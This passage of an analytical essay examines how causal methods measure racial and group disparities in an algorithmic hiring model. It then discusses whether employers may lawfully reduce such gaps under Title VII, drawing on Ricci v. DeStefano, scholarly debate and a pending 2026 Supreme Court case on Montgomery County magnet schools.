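A developer who removes only the effects of group can therefore leave a disparity that a plaintiff could challenge. Suppose a court rejects the certificate and the postcode, and the developer replaces them with a score of 0.44 for applicants from the region with many training centres and 0.36 for everyone else. These scores preserve exactly the part of the old gap that came through region. Changing an applicant's group would no longer affect the score, so every path-specific effect is zero. But the employer would shortlist 42% of A and 38% of B, because more of A grew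 up in that region. This gap falls just short of statistical significance with 1,000 applicants in each group, but with 10,000 it would be clearly significant, and the employer would have to justify using region.

### Objections to race as a cause

Some critics doubt that race has effects of the kind these calculations assume. The best-known version is the statistician Paul Holland's slogan "no causation without manipulation". Nobody can assign people to a race, so on Holland's view race is not a cause. Traag and Waltman answer that people have no trouble reasoning about hypothetical changes, such as what would have happened if a white person had been black.

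Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a law professor and sociologist at Yale, thinks that this debate misses the main problem. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), she accepts that people can manipulate the signs of race, but objects that the signs are not the same thing as race. Her title refers to a television sketch in which Murphy, a black comedian, disguises himself as a white man. Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann applied the argument to causal diagrams in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). The combined argument of the two papers is roughly as follows.

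1. To measure the effect of race, a researcher compares what happened to a person with what would have happened if only their race, and whatever follows from it, had been different.
2. This comparison has a definite meaning only if race is separate from its supposed effects, so that a researcher can alter one link in the diagram and leave the others, and the meaning of race, as they were. Causal researchers call this property modularity.
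3. Race and sex are social categories. Many of the things that diagrams show as their effects, such as where people live and how others treat them, are part of what gives the categories their meaning.
4. A researcher who changes race and holds those things fixed has changed only its signs, such as skin colour. A researcher who changes them as well is no longer studying the effect of a separate trait.
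5. The result therefore doesn't measure racial discrimination. To identify discrimination, people first need an account of what the category means in their society and why certain ways of treating its members are wrong.

The third premise matters most, and it is more convincing for some features than for others. In a segregated city, someone's neighbourhood comes close to being part of their race as a social position, while a certificate in electrical work does not. A defender of causal diagrams can also accept that segregation helps to define race in a society and still hold that a particular applicant's address has causes, including how landlords responded to her race.

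But even someone who rejects the third premise faces a version of the fourth, because "if this applicant were in A" can mean several things. In the example with region, it could mean that she is in A but grew up where she did, in which case the effect through the certificate is 4 points. It could also mean that she had a childhood typical of A, including the region where most of A grew up, in which case the effect is 8 points. We can't tell from the records which meaning is correct. Traag and Waltman acknowledge this difficulty when they ask whether a man's clothes and hairstyle should change if we imagine him as a woman. They say they have no definitive answer and that research should continue with more care about such questions. That is reasonable for research, but it gives a court no reason to prefer either figure.

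Other researchers have replied by changing what they measure. James Greiner and Donald Rubin, in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011), replace a person's race with the race that a decision maker perceives. The treatment begins when a recruiter first perceives the applicant's race, and everything that happened earlier counts as background. This gives the comparison a clear meaning and suits a disparate-treatment claim, but it is much less useful for disparate impact. The hiring model does not perceive anyone's group, so the effect would be zero, and the applicants' certificates and postcodes would be background facts instead of pathways that a business necessity set could permit or forbid.

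A second reply is to study exposure to a signal of race, such as a name. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers in Boston and Chicago about 5,000 fictitious résumés under randomly assigned names. Résumés with typically white names received about 50% more calls than those with typically black names. Maya Sen and Omar Wasow defend this kind of research in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2016) by treating race as a collection of elements, some of which researchers can vary one at a time.

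Kohler-Hausmann would say that such an experiment changes a sign of race, and that the result matters only because of what employers associate with the name. She seems right, but the experiment is good evidence of disparate treatment whether it changes race or only a sign of race. It is easy to repeat with a model, because an auditor can submit the same résumé twice and change only the name or the photograph. It can't explain a gap that comes through certificates, since the names are assigned at random and both sets of résumés have the same qualifications.

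The third reply is a descriptive decomposition, which doesn't require imagining a change in anyone's race. Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson suggested in 2014 that researchers ask how much of a racial gap would remain if another factor, such as income, had the same distribution in both groups. In the hiring example, giving group B the same share of certificate holders as group A would reduce the gap from 16 points to 8. The answer is the same with or without region, because the calculation doesn't depend on why fewer of B's applicants hold certificates. The decomposition is therefore closer to the legal question than a path-specific effect is, but it can't show whether the difference in certificates is unjust.

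### Which estimates survive

The objection matters least where an analyst can change something else instead of imagining a change of race. The analyst can still measure the direct effect of a name or a photograph on a model's score, as long as they describe it as the effect of that signal. They can also still measure each input's contribution to the gap, and that contribution has a definite size when the model simply adds its inputs together.

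The equal-effect requirement also still applies in a modified form. In the earlier version of the example with better performance records, the certificate contributes 8 points to the gap in scores and 6 to the gap in success. If region explains half the difference in certificates, the path-specific effects are 4 and 3. Either way, the model overstates the certificate's importance by a third. Nobody has to decide what it would mean for an applicant to belong to the other group.

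Estimates about individuals are much harder to defend, because what an applicant would have had in the other group depends on how much of the person's life the developer imagines changing. Dividing a gap into group effects and spurious effects has the same weakness, because the result depends on whether region counts as part of the change. A researcher studying the history of an inequality may have good reasons to choose one answer, but a plaintiff challenging the certificate doesn't need to choose, because the employer has to justify the same 8 points either way.

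## Whether a developer may lawfully reduce the gap

Suppose the employer in the hiring example decides it can't justify the 8 points that come through the postcode and wants to remove them. It could give every applicant the average postcode contribution, as before. Or it could keep the postcode, subtract 0.04 from the score of everyone in A and add 0.04 to the score of everyone in B. Both methods would produce the same shortlisting rates.

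| | Original model | Postcode dropped | Scores adjusted by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted from A | 48% | 44% | 44% |
| Shortlisted from B | 32% | 36% | 36% |
| Would succeed in the job, if the original scores are accurate | 426 of 800 | 403 of 800 | 420 of 800 |
| Do identical records get identical scores? | Yes | Yes | No |

The employer loses 6 good workers if it adjusts the scores and 23 if it drops the postcode. But Title VII almost certainly forbids adjusting the scores. Dropping the postcode is probably lawful, though that depends on when and why the employer does it.

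### Three uses of the protected trait

A developer has to know people's groups to find a gap. Methods for reducing the gap differ in how they then use that information.

| Use of the trait | Methods | Does the model need an applicant's group to score them? |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring a gap | Selection rates, audits of path-specific effects | No |
| Building or choosing a model | Fairness constraints, relabelled training data, a search for a model with a smaller gap | Usually not |
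| Scoring a person | Separate cutoffs, added points, some path-specific corrections | Yes |

Path-specific methods appear in every row. An auditor who finds that 8 points of the gap come through the postcode has only taken a measurement. Nabi and Shpitser's constraint, which limits the effect along barred pathways, belongs in the second row if the finished model receives only the certificate and the postcode. In their test on reoffending, however, they kept race in the constrained model.

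Correcting an individual's score generally requires that person's group as an input. Silvia Chiappa's approach would raise the score of a certificate holder from group B outside the favoured postcode, but would leave unchanged the score of someone from group A with the same record. Replacing the postcode with its average avoids this, and the employer then needs group data only to detect the problem.

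A model that never receives an applicant's group can still rely on a substitute for it. If the employer retrains the original model to minimise squared error under demographic parity, it gets roughly

score = 0.34 + 0.26 × T − 0.13 × P

Both groups now have a shortlisting rate of 40%. But living in the favoured postcode now lowers an applicant's score, even though people who live there are more likely to succeed. The penalty acts as a proxy for membership of A, and it also applies to the 300 applicants from B who live there. Only 358 of the 800 people on the shortlist would succeed. If the employer equalised the rates by moving each group's scores 0.08 towards the other's, 414 would.

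### The ban on adjusting scores

Subsection (l) of the Title VII provision in the U.S. Code bars employers from adjusting scores, setting different cutoffs or acting to "otherwise alter the results" of an employment-related test because of race, sex or another listed trait. Congress added the ban in 1991 to stop "race norming", which meant reporting each person's rank among test takers of the same racial group. Public employment offices had done this with a Labor Department aptitude test they used to refer people to employers, so a black applicant and a white applicant with the same raw score received different reported scores.

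Adding 0.04 to B's scores and subtracting 0.04 from A's does much the same thing. The subsection makes no exception for good motives. Chiappa's correction is meant to estimate what a fair score would have been, but it would very likely violate the ban as well, because it would give two people with identical records different scores based on their group.

An employer might argue that a model's score based on application forms isn't a "test", because the applicants aren't examined. This argument probably wouldn't help, because the employer could still be liable for disparate treatment, and a scoring formula that includes the applicant's group would be unusually clear evidence of it.

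### Ricci and the timing of a change

A formula that treats everyone alike can also create legal risk if the employer adopts it after seeing the results. The main authority is the Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain.

| Exam | White candidates who passed | Black candidates who passed | Hispanic candidates who passed |
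|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | 25 of 43 (58%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Captain | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

The city had to fill each vacancy from the three highest scorers, which ruled out every black candidate for the 15 posts then open. After a bitter public debate and threats of lawsuits from both sides, the city threw out the results. White and Hispanic firefighters who had passed the test sued, and won by five votes to four.

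The majority held that the city acted because of race when it rejected the results for having too many white high scorers, even though its aim was to avoid a disparate-impact lawsuit. Under the Court's standard, an employer may take race-based action to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" for believing that it would otherwise be liable. This standard falls between the firefighters' position, that avoiding liability could never excuse a race-based decision, and the city's, that good faith should be enough.

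New Haven's pass rates didn't meet that standard, even with one ratio as low as 0.34, because they supported only the first step of a disparate-impact claim. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams weren't job related or that it was refusing an equally valid alternative. It had paid a consultant $100,000 to develop the exams from interviews, ride-alongs and questionnaires about the jobs, but never asked for the technical report on the exams' validity.

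The alternatives the city suggested resemble changes to a model. One was to count the written exam for 30% of the total score instead of 60%, which would have let the city consider three black candidates. The Court found no evidence that the new weights would be equally valid, and said that changing them could well have broken the ban on altering scores by race. Another was banding, which meant rounding scores to whole numbers and treating candidates with the same rounded score as tied. Adopting banding after seeing the results, to make minority candidates' scores look higher, would have broken the ban.

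The Court was much more permissive about decisions made before a test is given. It said an employer may consider how to design the test so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. The consultant had deliberately oversampled minority firefighters when it studied the jobs, and had put two minority assessors on each three-person interview panel. The Court described both choices without criticism. Nobody had challenged them, so the Court did not rule on them, but its description is hard to reconcile with the idea that any attention to race makes a design unlawful. A developer who collects extra training data on group B does something quite similar.

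If the employer in the example rescores its 2,000 applicants without the postcode after noticing the gap, it is in roughly New Haven's position. It would be designing a test if it instead dropped the postcode before the next round of applications. Many models score applicants as they arrive, so the boundary will often be less clear than it is for an exam that everyone takes on one day. A court would probably ask whether the change affected people who already had scores.

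The employer is in a better position than New Haven in one respect, because few job applicants know that a model uses their postcode and hardly any would have prepared for it. New Haven's candidates had studied for months, and Frank Ricci, who has dyslexia, had spent more than $1,000 on materials and on paying a neighbour to read them onto tape. But the race-based decision was unlawful even without their lost effort, which the Court treated as making the injury worse.

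### Whether race-aware design is disparate treatment

Legal scholars disagree about how to classify a model built with race in mind. In *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020), Jason Bent imagines an algorithm that predicts which candidates would succeed as captains, and asks whether the employer may include race to offset the disparity it would otherwise produce. In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) expected courts to treat fairness methods as "algorithmic affirmative action". They saw a serious legal risk, because courts had come to reject numerical weights for race in university admissions, whatever their purpose.

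A developer who has to defend a model as affirmative action is in a weak position, and the legal risk has grown. The Supreme Court struck down race-conscious university admissions in 2023. It has not overruled its 1979 and 1987 decisions that let employers adopt limited affirmative action plans, but the Office of Legal Counsel raises the argument that later cases have fatally undermined them.

Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, argues that these scholars should first ask whether a race-aware method discriminates at all, and only then whether affirmative action law excuses it. A white plaintiff under Title VII must show that the employer took an adverse action against him because of his race. Employers routinely collect data on race, and may try to attract a more diverse applicant pool, without taking such action against anyone.

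Kim argues that developers can build several models that perform equally well, so there is no single correct model from which the fairer one departs. An applicant who would have done better under another version therefore hasn't necessarily lost anything he was entitled to. In her view, repairing flawed data or rethinking what the model should predict isn't disparate treatment, even when the developer's concern is racial bias. Other methods need to be judged individually by how they use race.

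This argument is convincing when a developer chooses among equally accurate models before using any of them. It is less convincing for the model that penalises the favoured postcode, because the developer has an unconstrained version to compare it with, and the penalty's only purpose is to move places from one group to the other. A certificate holder from A whose score fell from 0.70 to 0.46 would have a fairly concrete complaint.

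The Office of Legal Counsel takes nearly the opposite view. Its 2026 opinion says that "even facially race-neutral actions" are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter racial balance, and that the victims are members of the group that does worse as a result. On this view, an employer that dropped the postcode to narrow the gap would be discriminating against A, even if it did so before anyone applied.

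The authorities for this are weak. The lawyers cite *Callais*, which concerned government decisions, and a dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a school admissions case. Neither interprets Title VII. *Ricci* supports them better, because the majority rejected the argument that wanting to avoid a disparity isn't discriminatory intent. But the lawyers don't address the majority's statement that employers may think about race when they design a test.

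The lawyers' position is also hard to reconcile with the third step of a disparate-impact claim, which they accept. If a plaintiff's alternative is neither better nor cheaper than the current practice, the smaller disparity is the only reason to adopt it, and adopting it for that reason would apparently be intentional discrimination. The lawyers could answer that an employer with strong evidence of its own liability can use the exception in *Ricci*, but they stress that the Court has never decided whether that exception is constitutional.

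### The Montgomery County case

The Supreme Court may soon say more about neutral rules with a racial purpose. On 19 October 2026 it agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026), a dispute over four selective "magnet" middle schools in Maryland.

A consultant's 2016 report found racial disparities in admissions to these schools. The county then began to screen every fifth-grader, consider whether a child had academic peers at the local school, and compare test scores only among children from schools with similar poverty rates. According to the Association for Education Fairness' *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), the Asian American share of invitations to one science programme fell from 45.6% to 31.5%.

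The county switched to a lottery during the pandemic, but it still uses the poverty comparison to decide who can enter. According to the parents' figures, a child from one of the wealthiest schools needs a maths score at the district's 93rd percentile to enter the science lottery, while a child from one of the poorest needs a score at the 60th. This resembles race norming, except that the county sorts children by their school's poverty rate rather than by race. Asian American children are concentrated in the wealthier schools.

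The parents say the county wanted racial balance, and they quote board members who hoped the programmes would reflect the student population. The Montgomery County Board of Education's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) replies that those remarks concern the earlier system, and that different officials adopted the race-blind lottery because the pandemic had made an in-person exam impractical. The trial judge agreed that the parents had not plausibly alleged a discriminatory purpose behind the lottery.

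The Fourth Circuit did not reach that point. It upheld the dismissal because Asian American children still won at least as large a share of places as their share of applications. The First Circuit uses a similar rule, while the parents say that the Second and Third Circuits have rejected it. The Supreme Court will decide only whether plaintiffs must show that a neutral policy pushed their group's share of places below its share of applications, not whether the county discriminated. The parents' main brief is due on 10 December and the county's on 19 January.

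The parents are suing a public body under the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, which a disparity alone doesn't violate. They have to prove a discriminatory purpose, and can use a disparity as evidence of it. Under the established reading of Title VII, a disparate-impact plaintiff doesn't have to prove a discriminatory purpose.

The hiring example shows what is at stake in the choice of benchmark. Suppose the employer is a city. Group A makes up 50% of its applicants and 60% of its shortlist. Dropping the postcode reduces A's share of the shortlist to 55%, and demographic parity reduces it to 50%. Neither takes A below its share of applicants, so under the Fourth Circuit's rule A's applicants would lose even if the city had written down that it wanted fewer of them. Somin (2026), in *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students*,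 objects that this would license deliberate discrimination against minorities. (His wife represented the plaintiffs in the Virginia case that established the rule.)

That objection is strong, but comparing a group's results with its results under the old policy is also flawed, because it treats the old policy as the fair one, an assumption Kim criticises. A court could avoid both problems by looking directly at the evidence of purpose, but it would then have to decide which purposes are discriminatory, which the justices haven't addressed.

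Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* reports that the case could affect how disparate impact works in employment. Any effect on private employers would be indirect, because the equal-protection guarantee doesn't bind them. But courts borrow from constitutional cases when they interpret Title VII, and the "strong basis in evidence" standard came from those cases. If the parents win, a public employer that changed its model to alter the racial balance could more easily face a trial over its motives.

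### The employer's reasons for dropping the postcode

The safest reason for dropping the postcode is that it doesn't predict good work. Suppose the employer has the better performance records described earlier, in which success depends only on the certificate. Removing the postcode then corrects an error and barely reduces the number of shortlisted people who would succeed, from 382 to about 380 out of 800. Even on the Office of Legal Counsel's view, an employer that acted for this reason would not be discriminating. If it had to rescore people who had already applied, it could also point to a large disparity and good evidence that the postcode wasn't job related, which is much more than New Haven had.

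An employer that drops the postcode only to reduce the gap takes a greater risk, especially if the postcode predicts success. *Ricci* probably allows it to leave the postcode out of a new model, but the Justice Department would call that intentional discrimination. The Department's lenient reading of business necessity makes the employer's position worse. If a plausible story about short commutes is enough to justify the postcode, the employer faces no real prospect of disparate-impact liability, and so has no strong basis in evidence for a race-based change. Illinois bans the use of zip codes as a proxy, which gives an employer there a separate legal reason to drop the postcode.

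None of these reasons would make it safe to adjust group B's scores. An employer with strong evidence against its own model might try to rely on *Ricci*'s exception, but the Court described banding after the results as unavailable "as a matter of law", which suggests that the exception doesn't extend to the ban on altering scores. The employer would do better to test each model it is considering on past applicants' records, compare the gaps, and choose the inputs before it scores any current applicants.
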